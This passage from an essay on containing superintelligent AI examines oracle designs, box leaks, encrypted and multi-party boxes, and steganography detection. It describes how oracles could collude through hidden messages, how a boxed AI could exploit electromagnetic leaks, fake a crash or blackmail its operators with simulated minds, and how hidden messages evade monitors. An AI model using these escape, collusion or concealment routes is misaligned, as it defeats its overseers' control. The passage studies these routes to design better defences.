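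The company with a profit of 6 shows what can go wrong. If people will read a forecast of 6 from oracle B, oracle A should forecast 7.8. If people will read 7.8 from A, B should forecast 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. The only forecast that neither would need to revise is 10.5, the self-fulfilling one. Neither oracle has the goal of influencing the company, but together they end up with the kind of answer that the design was meant to exclude. If a question has several self-fulfilling answers, the oracles could settle on any of them.

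Erasing both answers in the same runs would solve this, but it would require rival companies to share a random draw. If A's and B's answers are instead erased independently, each in 1% of runs, people still read B's answer in 99% of the runs that count towards A's reward.

Armstrong later described a more alarming possibility, in which two counterfactual oracles could each hide in their forecasts a design for an AI that would reward the other. Oracle A gains nothing from its message, because it gets no reward in the runs in which people read it. It gains when its answer is erased and people build the AI that B described. Each oracle helps the other, as Christiano's genies do when they sacrifice themselves for the group, but it gives up almost nothing and neither oracle has to be destroyed.

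Whether oracles would make such a bargain depends on how they reason. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes has no reason to start one. But Armstrong found that it could still join if the other oracle committed first, because the AI built from that oracle's message could reward only those that had cooperated. For the bargain to work, people would also have to find the hidden design, build the AI and lose control of it before the scorer looked up the result. This is much more plausible for a ten-year forecast than for a forecast of tomorrow's weather.

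A second oracle isn't necessary if a hostile AI is going to appear anyway and take control of the reward. The low-bandwidth oracle faces this danger too. cousin_it, who had worried about conspiring genies, worked out how it could affect a counterfactual oracle. Suppose an oracle forecasts the price of wheat in two days' time, and a hostile AI will take over the world tomorrow. In an erased run, the AI could find the stored forecast and set the price of wheat to match it, giving the oracle a perfect score. It would do this only if the forecast contained a message that would lead people, in the runs where they read it, to build the hostile AI a day sooner.

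The AI would accept a loss in one version of events for a benefit it receives only in another. Dai's paperclip machine had to consider this kind of bargain, and nobody knows whether a real AI would keep it. If it would, the danger could spread to earlier and earlier oracles, because an AI that people build early because of one oracle's message could fall within the forecast period of an earlier oracle. Armstrong called this a hard problem with no clean solution.

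Operators have three partial remedies. They can ask only for forecasts a few minutes ahead, which leaves a hostile AI very little time to take over and reward the oracle. They can agree on a date that no forecast may span, which breaks the chain. Or they can stop using all oracles for a while after each erasure, so that nobody reads another oracle's message before the erased forecast is scored. The chain also can't create a hostile AI, only make one arrive sooner, although two oracles that bargain directly might create one. All this is very speculative, but the objections apply to the arbitrarily intelligent oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke set out to make safe.

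### Safe answers and unsafe thinking

In *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) replies to cousin_it that the counterfactual design addresses unsafe answers but doesn't constrain the oracle's reasoning. Even if the oracle gives exactly the answer its designers want, they haven't controlled how it finds that answer.

In the formula for the expected reward, an oracle loses εv because it is uncertain, and it can reduce v by learning more or calculating further. Cutting its typical error from 10 to 5 would reduce v from 100 to 25 and raise its expected reward by 0.75. That is at least 75 million times the expected reward it would lose by including the hidden message in the earlier example. So the reward that gives the oracle no reason to manipulate its readers also gives it a strong reason to seek more data and computing power, and therefore a reason to use any physical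 leak it found in the box.

SilentCal's remedy is an oracle that is certain its actions have no effects, either on the world it observes or on its own internal state. It would write down correct answers because it values doing so, not because it expects anyone to read them. The idea makes a safety feature out of a known defect in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI doesn't represent itself as part of the world, so it can't work out that dropping an anvil on itself would destroy it. This would be a serious fault in a robot, but a boxed oracle has few ways to destroy itself.

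Suppose this oracle needs a calculation that would take too long on its own computer. It accidentally takes over computers around the world, and they send back the result. It can't conclude that it caused this, so it probably decides that a physical AI just like itself exists and did the work. It might even understand exactly how that AI could escape, but it wouldn't try the same thing because it believes its own attempts would achieve nothing.

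SilentCal warns that the oracle might reason that it and this imagined twin think alike, and so do whatever it wants the twin to do, including escaping. SilentCal expects an oracle that considers only the effects of its own actions to leave that to the twin. Such an oracle could still choose self-fulfilling forecasts, because it would expect people to read the twin's identical answer. SilentCal therefore thinks the oracle would also need a safeguard like Armstrong's, and labels the whole proposal "Likely wrong, but I don't know how".

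The commenter Matthew Barnett thought it risky to give an AI a false picture of the world, because it might behave even worse if it ever got out. SilentCal worried less about this, since an escaped superintelligence with accurate beliefs would be as bad as anything could be. SilentCal worried more that the false belief would not last. The oracle might build a helper that tries things at random and repeats whatever works, and such a helper could exploit a leak without any belief about what its actions do. For the same reason, SilentCal doubted that the method could work for an AI that learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning, a common stage in training today's language models, is a form of trial and error.

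In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes (2019) proposes a system that would build a model of the world from data such as the contents of the internet, without any concept of itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might know about the project from the news, but it wouldn't conclude that it was the system in the reports. To get a cure for cancer, people would ask it for the most likely course of events in which somebody discovers one within ten years, and then try the treatment from that scenario.

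A commenter agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but replied that nobody has any idea how to build one. Knowing that one affects the world often helps in predicting it, so training for accurate predictions may produce the self-knowledge that Byrnes wants to avoid. Byrnes accepted that one of the original examples was doubtful, replaced the proposal with another in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note there about no longer being excited by this direction.

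Rubi and Johannes describe the choice between these approaches. An oracle can understand its real situation but have the goal of forecasting a world in which nobody reads its answer. Developers have some idea how to use erasures to train this. Alternatively, the oracle can be unaware that people will read its answers, which would be safer because it couldn't plan to influence its readers. But developers would have to find and remove everything the oracle knows about itself, or keep that information out of the training data. They point out that the oracle might still infer the missing information from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

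Bengio and colleagues cite the idea of disconnecting an oracle from the effects of its answers as an inspiration for their disinterested predictor, but they allow the predictor to know that people will read its forecasts and to predict what those people will do as a result. They want to train the system inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop aims of its own, whereas earlier work mostly tried to contain a finished superintelligence that already had them.

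## Whether a box with no output can still affect the world

SilentCal feared that an oracle would use any physical leak it found in its box, and an AI could look for leaks whether or not the box had an output channel. The proof about unused output covers only influence through the output's content, so it doesn't show that a sealed box is inert. For the whole box to be inert, nothing the AI does, including how heavily it uses its processor, can affect the probabilities of events outside.

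Many people think engineers could come close to this. One participant in *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* said that a lead box at the bottom of the ocean would defeat every escape route suggested so far in the thread. Another thought it would be much easier to build an AI that rapidly improves itself than one that can break out of an even stronger lead box in orbit around the Sun. Somebody proposed an escape through unknown laws of physics, but admitted that another name for such a process is "magic".

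Ordinary physics mostly supports the idea that seawater can isolate a boxed computer. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A one-megahertz wave loses about 63% of its strength every 25 centimetres, which leaves only about two billionths of it after five metres. Sound is harder to stop because it travels very well through water, so the designers would need something like a vacuum gap around the computer. They would also need to put the generator inside the box so that no power cable runs through the wall. The computer will fail if its heat can't escape, and the AI can vary that heat by changing how hard it works. A running computer therefore always has some effect on its surroundings, but detecting the changes in heat would take a sensitive thermometer next to the box.

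### Leaks and their receivers

Few projects would put their computers on the sea floor, and the thread's original example was an ordinary computer without the usual outputs. An AI inside it could perhaps vary the current in its hardware so that the power cable acted as an antenna, or make its components produce sounds like speech. Its power use would also affect the electricity company's records. Participants were sceptical because they expected filters to stop most signals on the power line and interference from other computers to drown out the rest. One described the electricity records as "Few bits a month that no one would extract and summarize."

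Interference doesn't block a signal completely, as Lampson noted about covert channels. Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

Here B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If the bandwidth is 1 hertz and the signal is a thousandth as strong as the noise, the capacity is about 0.0014 bits per second, or 125 bits a day. In a little over two days, an AI could send 256 bits, the amount that one developer of an encrypted box considered too much to let out. But only a receiver that records the signal continuously and knows how to decode it can recover those bits, which rules out an electricity company that reads the meter once a month.

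A programmer in the same thread thought that real projects would fail for more mundane reasons. A circuit board might contain an undocumented Bluetooth chip, and designing special hardware without such surprises could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Military organisations have worked on isolation since the 1950s with only modest success. So a leak is quite plausible if the operators use ordinary computers in an office, but much less plausible if they use a purpose-built vault.

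### The 131-B2

The American military had learned about such leaks during the Second World War. *TEMPEST* (Friedman, 1972), a once-secret history of the problem from the US National Security Agency, describes a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2. The Army and Navy used it to encrypt teletype messages by combining them with random characters from a tape that was used only once. If the tape is truly random and stays secret, no amount of calculation can break this method.

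A researcher testing a 131-B2 cipher machine in a Bell laboratory noticed by accident that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room each time the machine advanced a step. By studying the spikes, he could read the message that the machine was encrypting. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that an enemy could do this in practice, so Bell's engineers set up in a building in New York, about 80 feet across the street from one of the Corps's cipher centres. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

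Bell then built a modified machine with shielding and filters. The engineers had to encase it almost completely, which made it hard to cool, repair and operate. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control an area about 100 feet in diameter around their centres. Bell's engineers, 80 feet away, would have been outside that area. After the war, most of the people involved returned to civilian life, and the military apparently forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951 while experimenting with the same machine, and read messages about a quarter of a mile along the signal line.

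(Some accounts give a range of 800 metres for the 131-B2, but there seems to be no credible source for this. The figure may come from Friedman's remark that emissions from such equipment in general can sometimes travel half a mile or more through the air.)

Government engineers then tested every other cipher machine they had, and all of them radiated. Surprisingly, a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil a sound recording, but soundproofing a room with ordinary acoustic tiles made eavesdropping easier because it reduced the echoes.

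The 131-B2 shows that a mathematically perfect method can still fail because of the machine that carries it out. An AI might leak more than the 131-B2 did, since nobody designed that machine to send signals and it had no aims. But the people who picked up the 131-B2's signals were experts who knew the machine and were trying to read it, and a boxed AI's signal would be useless if it reached only passers-by.

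An important AI project might attract expert listeners, though. Friedman describes an American officer in Japan who, in 1962, found a carefully hidden antenna about a hundred feet from his small cipher centre. It was gone by the next day. A foreign government spying on an AI laboratory this way would want the laboratory's secrets, but it might instead record whatever the AI had chosen to transmit.

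### People who look inside

Operators who never read a sealed AI's output may still open the box to repair it. One suggestion in the thread on isolated AI was that the AI could pretend to crash and wait for somebody to connect something. This is more plausible than an escape by radio, because people often connect things to computers that stop working. The AI would need to know roughly what its operators will do, but it would not need to discover new physics.

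Researchers may also want to study how the AI thinks, but reading a system's internals is another way of reading its output. *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* (2022) makes this argument about tools that translate the activity inside an AI into something people can understand. The post is about the danger that an AI under study could use these tools to act on the people studying it. This is a simpler danger than the one researchers often worry about, that a deceptive AI would hide its plans from the tools.

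If researchers copy one gigabyte of the AI's memory, the copy can carry up to 8 billion bits. The AI can't use all of that for messages, because it needs much of its memory for its own work and doesn't choose where the researchers look. Researchers could read less by having a tool report only one small number, however much memory it examines. But then they learn much less, and the tool could also receive messages from the AI, because it processes everything the AI has put in that memory.

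A box that people open for repairs or research therefore has an output, although they may not think of it as one. The claim that a sealed box is inert applies only if the operators are prepared to destroy the machine without finding out what went wrong.

### Effects that need no message

Some of a boxed AI's effects on the world, such as its electricity use, don't depend on its output. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a computer that draws one megawatt costs about $876,000 a year to power, whatever the AI inside is doing.

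A more serious effect is that other people may copy the AI. Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposes sealing an AI behind encryption. In the comments, he agreed that the mere existence of the code for a hostile AI is probably dangerous, since somebody could run it without a box. He also doubted that a secure box would last long once the AI was doing productive work for society. People would want more from it, and it "would almost certainly get let out without ever saying anything at all."

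This is the most plausible of the dangers that need no message, because it requires only ordinary ambition and competition, and nothing clever from the AI. The danger comes from the decision to build the AI, so boxing it can't prevent the danger, though keeping the project secret might.

In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov suggested that an AI might create extraordinary people in its mind and use them as leverage over its operators. "Moral value can manipulate your concerns, even as you prevent causal influence," he wrote. Christiano replied that if an AI could manipulate people without saying anything to them, the danger would exist before anyone boxed the AI, or could even design it. Another participant thought this went too far, because a real AI would weigh on people's minds more than an imaginary one.

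Somebody suggested hiring guards with no conscience. Nesov answered that this dealt with his example but not with the general problem, since the AI might tempt such guards with recipes for extraordinarily tasty food or schemes for getting rich. Another participant imagined being the operator who switches the box on. He expected his first thought to be "I really wish I hadn't done that," because he would immediately believe that the AI could create humanlike minds, that they would die if he switched it off, and that it could torture them until he released it.

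The threat needs no message because an operator can work it out alone. But this also weakens the AI's reason to carry it out. If the box is completely sealed, the operator sees the same thing whether the AI tortures a million people or none, so torturing them doesn't make release more likely. An AI that considers only what its own actions cause would gain nothing by it. One that reasoned like the genies who sacrifice themselves for the group might do it anyway, if it believed that operators give in to AIs of the kind that carry out such threats. It would lose that reason too if operators were known never to give in.

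Even if this kind of blackmail is unlikely, operators may have a duty to a conscious AI, or to conscious beings inside it. A perfect seal would stop the operators from finding out whether anyone in the box was suffering. That concern could change what they do, even if the AI didn't intend it. For example, they might open the box.

### A box made of encryption

Christiano assumed that a superintelligence might use the heat and radiation from its computer even if no person had to read an output. To deal with these physical leaks without relying on walls, he proposed running the AI in encrypted form, so that the computer would carry out every step of the AI's thinking without holding any readable information about it.

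This requires homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data without decrypting it. Suppose a computer has to add 7 and 5 without learning either number. The owner adds a secret random number to each, say 40 to the first and 33 to the second, and gives the computer 47 and 38. The computer returns 85, and the owner subtracts 73 to get 12. (To hide the numbers perfectly, the owner would pick the secret numbers at random from 0 to 99 and keep only the last two digits of every sum.)

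This trick works only for addition. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows multiplication, and any program can be built from additions and multiplications of 0s and 1s. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown that such encryption is possible if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard to solve.

Christiano wanted to use the box to get a friendly AI out of an unfriendly one. The procedure is as follows:

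1. The operators create a public key for encrypting data and a secret key for decrypting it. They keep the secret key well away from the computer that will run the AI.
2. They encrypt the AI's program and all the information about the world that it needs.
3. The computer runs the encrypted program for a fixed time and produces an encrypted answer. The operators then destroy the AI.
4. An automatic checker, which also works on encrypted data, tests whether the answer is the program of an AI that is certifiably friendly. The operators decrypt only the result of the test, which is a single bit.
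5. If the result is "no", they stop. If it is "yes", they run the new AI, still in encrypted form, and decrypt its output.

Until the fourth step, the AI can't affect the world in any way that anyone could detect by a feasible calculation. Imagine two encrypted programs of the same length, one of them the hostile AI and the other a harmless program. Let T be any event that people could check for, such as the building burning down. Then:

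|P(T; AI) − P(T; harmless program)| ≤ δ

Here δ is a tiny number that depends on the strength of the encryption. If the AI could make a fire noticeably more likely, people could tell the two encrypted programs apart by watching for fires, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the AI can't make a fire noticeably more likely.

Years later, a commenter objected that an AI might send Morse code by pausing its calculations in a pattern. Christiano answered that the AI has no way to pause, because the computer goes through the same operations whatever the AI is thinking. Leaks such as that of the 131-B2 come from machines that handle a secret key or an unencrypted message. The computer running the encrypted AI has neither, so its emissions can't leak them.

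Encrypting the AI's computation gives a much better reason to think the box is inert than a thick wall does, because nobody has to list the possible leaks in advance. It also stops people from looking inside, at least as long as they don't use the secret key. But it doesn't remove the effects that need no message. The computer still uses electricity, other people may still build their own version, and the operators can't check whether the AI is suffering.

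### The key and the hard problem

The guarantee doesn't cover the computer that holds the secret key. Christiano acknowledged that calculations with the key usually leak some data as radiation, which a sufficiently powerful AI might recover from enough sensor readings. He suggested doing those calculations on a quantum computer or, for the "fantastically paranoid", destroying the key. The operators would then need a new tool that could decrypt an approved answer and nothing else. Such a tool would also help prevent a problem that a commenter pointed out, which is that operators with the full key might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity.

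One candidate is program obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable but still able to run. The operators could hide the key inside a program that decrypts only answers that pass the test. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, described new research on a weaker form, in which nobody can tell apart the disguised versions of two programs that do the same thing, and called it "a pretty amazing theoretical result". Christiano later agreed that obfuscation would be the more natural tool for his box, although he expected it to be even less competitive than homomorphic encryption.

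Other commenters thought it reckless to rely on a code designed by people to contain a superintelligence. Christiano replied that the designers were up against a mathematical problem, and that the AI's intelligence was irrelevant. "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right," he wrote. This is correct if the problem is too hard for any computer. But nobody has proved that it is, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

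AI may soon give people better evidence about how secure encryption is. Willison (2026) quotes a July assessment that treats AI as a massive new capability for breaking codes and calls the timing good, because the world is just now choosing new encryption methods. If AI systems attack the problems underlying these methods for years and fail, people will have more reason to trust the methods. They still won't know whether a more capable system would succeed, and they have to choose which problem to rely on before they run that system.

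### What encryption costs

Estimates of the slowdown from fully homomorphic encryption range from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. A calculation that normally takes a day would take almost three years at the lower figure and about 2,700 years at the higher one. In 2010, Christiano guessed that the methods of the time might make a program a couple of billion times slower even with special hardware. He hoped researchers could eventually reduce this to about 100 times.

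Encrypted computation has become faster since then. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter language model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or somewhat under 100 words. A rival system took 1,651.9 seconds on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Theirs was 4.51 times as fast on the same hardware, so it took about six minutes. Without encryption, the chip should need something like a hundredth of a second, so the slowdown is probably in the tens of thousands.

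Even this is an easier task than Christiano's. Fan and colleagues encrypted the input to protect a user's text from the company running the model, whereas the box requires operators to encrypt the AI as well. The model is also tiny compared with the leading systems of 2026. *TurboFHE* (2026), which divides such calculations among several chips, still describes them as "computationally intensive and memory demanding".

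A laboratory racing others won't accept a ten-thousandfold slowdown, and probably not even a tenfold one. The box is more plausible for a short, very important calculation than for everyday AI use. It would be hardest to use in training, which takes far more computation than a single answer.

### Dividing the AI among three computers

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026), a LessWrong post from July, proposes a faster method that doesn't depend on any computational problem being hard to solve. It uses secure multi-party computation, which cryptographers developed in the 1980s. The operators divide the AI's program among three computers so that no single computer has any information about it, and the three run it together.

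To hide a number, the operators draw a line that starts at that number and has a random slope. They give each computer the height of the line at a different point. One height reveals nothing about the number, because a line from any starting number could pass through it, but two heights are enough to reconstruct the line. The table shows this for the numbers 3 and 5, with slopes of 4 and 9. The arithmetic uses only the numbers from 0 to 10 and starts again at 0 after 10, so 14 becomes 3.

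| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights of the line that hides 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Heights of the line that hides 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Each computer adds its two numbers. The three sums lie on a new line, which starts at 8, the sum of 3 and 5. The operators can work out the 8 from any two of the sums, but no computer can work it out from its own sum alone. Multiplication is harder because the products lie on a curve instead of a line, and the computers have to exchange messages to turn the result back into a line.

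The post includes a demonstration in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that can in principle perform any computation. A large pattern ran at about a third of its normal speed, which is much faster than with homomorphic encryption, but the program kept all three sets of numbers on one computer. In real use, the sets would have to be on computers far apart, because anything that picked up the numbers from two of them could reconstruct the AI's program. Physical leaks therefore matter again, and the post reports that researchers have confirmed them over distances of up to 87.5 metres. It recommends at least one kilometre between computers.

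Moving the computers farther apart slows the computation. A message takes at least 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so if the computers are a kilometre apart, a program that needs a billion exchanges one after another would spend almost an hour waiting for them. The computers can save time by handling many multiplications in the same exchange, though this helps less when each step depends on the one before.

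The security proof for this method is well established, but it assumes that the computers follow the rules and that nothing passes between them except the permitted messages. The post itself also gives a reason for caution, since its author had previously recommended a quantum encryption scheme that supposedly offered perfect secrecy, and later found that outsiders could extract information from it.

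### Certifying a mind built by an enemy

An encrypted or divided AI whose answer nobody ever decrypts is about as close to inert as a running computer can be, and it is as useless as the box on the sea floor. Christiano's box becomes useful only when the operators decrypt the result of the friendliness test, and Yudkowsky objected to that test. The plan makes sense only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind made by one is friendly, but cannot build a friendly AI themselves. Yudkowsky considered this combination very unlikely.

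The proofs Yudkowsky had in mind would help well-meaning programmers preserve their intentions while an AI repeatedly modified itself. Checking a finished mind from an enemy would require much stronger methods. Another commenter compared the plan to making space suits for horses, which nobody needed because by the time people could get to the Moon, they could also build electric rovers.

Christiano replied that people were also very unlikely to be able to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He thought the superintelligence could write the proof of friendliness itself, leaving people the easier job of checking it. They would still need a formal language to define "friendly", and he conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. He wrote, "I guess we can both be right concurrently, and then we are in trouble."

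The test also has to be almost perfect. If it wrongly approves even a few dangerous programs out of a vast number, a superintelligence that is looking for them may find one. The operators would then run the dangerous program and read its output, even though the encryption had worked as planned. One commenter also suggested that a hostile AI might do best to give no answer, hoping that its disappointed operators would run a similar AI with more resources.

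Christiano added a note to the post saying the friendliness test wasn't essential. Operators could use the same box for any problem with a single correct answer and a reliable way to check it. Much later, he commented that he thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

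## Whether inspection can find a hidden payload

Christiano designed the friendliness test to inspect an answer before anyone read it. With a reliable test for every kind of payload, operators could let a boxed AI write freely, discard the bad outputs and read the rest safely. Whether inspection can reliably find a payload depends on its kind. A coded message may leave no statistical trace, but rewriting the output can destroy it. A slanted argument or a flawed design is in plain view and survives rewriting, so somebody has to recognise the harm in it.

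### Testing for a statistical difference

Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000) treats the warden's job in the prisoners' problem as a statistical test. A sender produces either innocent outputs or outputs with a hidden message, and the warden has to work out which. The warden knows how often each output occurs in either case and lacks only the secret key.

Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent sender produces the output x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message does. Cachin measures how well the message is hidden by the relative entropy between the two:

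D = Σ P(x) log2 (P(x) / Q(x))

D is zero if an innocent AI produces each output exactly as often as an AI that is sending messages. Suppose two steps of a proof can come in either order. The innocent AI puts them in alphabetical order 50% of the time, and the AI that is sending messages does so 56% of the time. Then D is 0.5 log2(0.5/0.56) + 0.5 log2(0.5/0.44), or about 0.01 bits.

Let α be the probability that the inspector accuses an innocent sender, and β the probability that the inspector misses a hidden message. Processing an output can lose evidence about where it came from but can't add any. The inspector's verdict is a result of such processing, so:

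α log2(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log2((1 − α) / β) ≤ D

For an inspector who never raises a false alarm, α is 0. The first term disappears and the second becomes log2(1/β), so β ≥ 2^(−D). If D is 0.01, the inspector misses at least 99.3% of the hidden messages. The inspector can catch any of the other 0.7% only if hidden messages sometimes produce outputs that an innocent AI never would. In the example, both orders also occur in innocent proofs, so this inspector can't catch any hidden messages.

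Accepting some false alarms doesn't help an inspector much. At the same D, an inspector who flags 5% of innocent outputs can catch at most about 8% of those with hidden messages, while flagging 5% of all outputs at random would catch 5%.

The inspector can detect hidden payloads more reliably with many outputs. Cachin shows that the best achievable miss rate falls roughly exponentially with the number of independent outputs. In a thousand pairs of steps, the innocent AI would put about 500 in alphabetical order, and the AI hiding a payload would put about 560. An inspector who raises the alarm above 526 would accuse about 5% of innocent AIs and miss about 2% of those hiding payloads. But if an AI hides one payload in one answer, the inspector has no such series to study.

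If D is exactly zero, an inspector can't detect the payload even with a million outputs. This happens if an innocent AI would order the steps at random and the hidden message looks random too. Cachin gives the example of a sender who normally sends random bits and can replace them with a perfectly encrypted message, but adds that no warden would let prisoners send random bits.

Operators can be equally strict with an AI, and inspection works much better when they remove its free choices. In the earlier example of a proof with 1,024 versions, they could demand alphabetical order for all ten pairs of steps. An innocent AI then has only one acceptable proof. If a disobedient AI still picks one of the 1,024 versions to send a random-looking message, D is 10 bits. The inspector misses the message only when it happens to require alphabetical order throughout, which occurs one time in 1,024.

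### Tests that a real inspector could run

Cachin's limits apply even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, consider a warden who has only a realistic amount. This warden can collect innocent messages and even choose what the sender has to hide. The warden's advantage is:

| Pr(alarm; hidden message) − Pr(alarm; innocent message) |

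A warden who flags 5.1% of hidden messages and 5% of innocent ones has an advantage of 0.001, the difference between the two rates. Hopper and colleagues call a scheme secure if no warden with a feasible amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

Secure schemes for hiding messages provably exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and multiplying two large prime numbers is probably an example. The converse also holds, because a secure hiding scheme is a form of encryption that requires one-way functions. A practical test that could defeat every hiding scheme would therefore defeat most of modern cryptography. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but it would be unwise to rely on a box that is safe only if they don't.

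The theorem also assumes that the sender and receiver have a shared secret key, or a public key in one version. Innocent messages must be varied enough that every possible next piece of a message has a probability below one half. The sender must also be able to draw perfect samples of innocent messages, each suited to what has gone before. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their schemes, since a person may be unable to produce several independent versions of the same letter. It is less of an obstacle for a language model, which produces text by sampling anyway, although software outside the model normally makes the random draws.

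For a boxed AI, the key is probably the harder requirement to meet, and the theorem doesn't show how to agree on one. The result also doesn't apply to a payload aimed at the operators, who don't have a key.

### When there is no innocent output to compare

Both models assume a known standard of innocent output. Cachin concedes that a fixed and known distribution is somewhat unrealistic. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that the requirement is circular for the written reasoning of language models, because researchers would have to know which samples are innocent before they could collect them. Samples from another model may not help, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. Odd wording is also an unreliable sign of a hidden message, since it can be a harmless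 by-product of training and a hidden message can look entirely ordinary.

The operators of an oracle have no answers they know to be clean, not even the first. If the oracle hides something in every answer from the start, they will learn to regard answers with hidden content as normal.

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what readers can do with a text instead of how it looks. They compare a receiver, who may know a code, with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. If U is the success rate, the steganographic gap is:

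(U_receiver with text − U_receiver without) − (U_sentinel with text − U_sentinel without)

In one test, the researchers trained a model to keep track of coin flips in private code words. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a model that had not learned the code by only about 4. The researchers had to create the concealment because they consider current language models' ability to hide information only nascent.

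This method can detect a hidden message even if the text is statistically perfect, because it doesn't depend on the text looking unusual. But the operators need a receiver to test, and they may have no idea who or what a boxed AI's receiver would be. They also have to choose the right task, since the same text can show no gap on one task and a large gap on another. They will miss a message that takes effect only after the test ends.

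Another experiment shows a limit of this test that matters more for boxed AI. A model summarised loan applications from a dataset in which every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant accepted. The researchers penalised it for mentioning nationality and rewarded it for a negative tone about English applicants and a positive tone about Welsh ones. The gap was not positive, because a model without this training could read the tone just as well. Anwar and colleagues expected this, since a code that everyone can read isn't steganography by their definition. But a loan officer who trusted the summaries could still reject people for being English. An oracle's slanted report would also pass the test, because the slant works on every reader.

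### Destroying a message without finding it

Operators can destroy a coded message without finding it. Hopper and colleagues mention that postal censors in the Second World War often deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random, in case they contained a secret. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built a more careful version for computer networks, an "active warden" that alters the traffic passing through it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which worked on such wardens, describes the aim as preserving the open communication while removing extraneous or ambiguous information.

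The warden reduces each message to what Fisk and colleagues call its minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that is good enough for the user but destroys the hidden content. This level is easiest to find for formats with strict rules. If a standard requires computers to ignore a certain field, for example, the warden can fill that field with zeros without affecting anyone. Fisk and colleagues conclude that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in such formats with high assurance. Images are harder because the warden can change them only as much as viewers will tolerate, and no written rule defines that limit.

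A formal proof is more like network traffic. A simple program can put interchangeable steps in alphabetical order and rename the lemmas L1, L2 and so on. This erases a message in the order of the steps and a threat spelled out by the lemmas' initials. If the 1,024 proofs differ only in the order of their steps, the program turns them all into the same proof, so the AI can't send a message by choosing among them. The AI might still be able to choose between two proofs that use different ideas, which would let it send one bit.

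An engineering report is more like an image, because the same content can be written in countless ways and no program can reliably reduce them all to one. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden who can replace every message with a new innocent one destroys all hidden content, so their proofs that a hidden message can survive tampering assume a limit on what the warden may change. The operators must also limit their changes, because they want to keep the engineering.

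Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, measured how well paraphrasing removes hidden messages from ordinary prose. They hid short messages in the word choices of 104 answers from language models, then had a small language model paraphrase either everything or only what a detector flagged.

| Answers rewritten | Hidden messages disrupted | Innocent answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
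| Those flagged by a sensitive detector | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Those flagged by a detector set to avoid false alarms | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The cautious detector flagged hidden messages no more often than innocent answers, so almost every message reached its receiver even though the rewriter could have destroyed it. Companies that serve millions of users may have good reasons not to rewrite every answer, but the operators of an oracle that answers a few important questions a day have much less reason to rely on a detector instead.

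The experiment was small, and the messages were only one to four bits long. Dimgba and Williams counted a message as disrupted if the receiver could not recover all of it, so parts of a disrupted message may have survived. They used language models, not people, to judge how useful the rewritten answers remained. A rewriter could also harm a technical report by changing "may fail" to "will fail".

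### When the meaning is the payload

An accurate paraphrase of a misleading argument is still misleading. Having the rewriter shorten the argument might help, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was less persuasive when it had to be brief. But a summary can keep the slant of the original while dropping the details that would have let a reader notice it.

Rewriting is even less effective against a flawed design. The cancer drug that later destroys the liver has a fault in the molecule itself, so any accurate description of the molecule preserves the fault. A rewriter could remove it only by changing the drug, and would need to know a lot about the liver to do that safely. The operators need to find out whether the design itself would do harm.

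*Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues that no general procedure can answer this question for computer programs. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

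Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists. It takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people. The proof uses it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, with no connection to the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops, so it does harm if T stops and not otherwise.
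4. Ask the harm checker about the new program. Its answer also reveals whether T stops.

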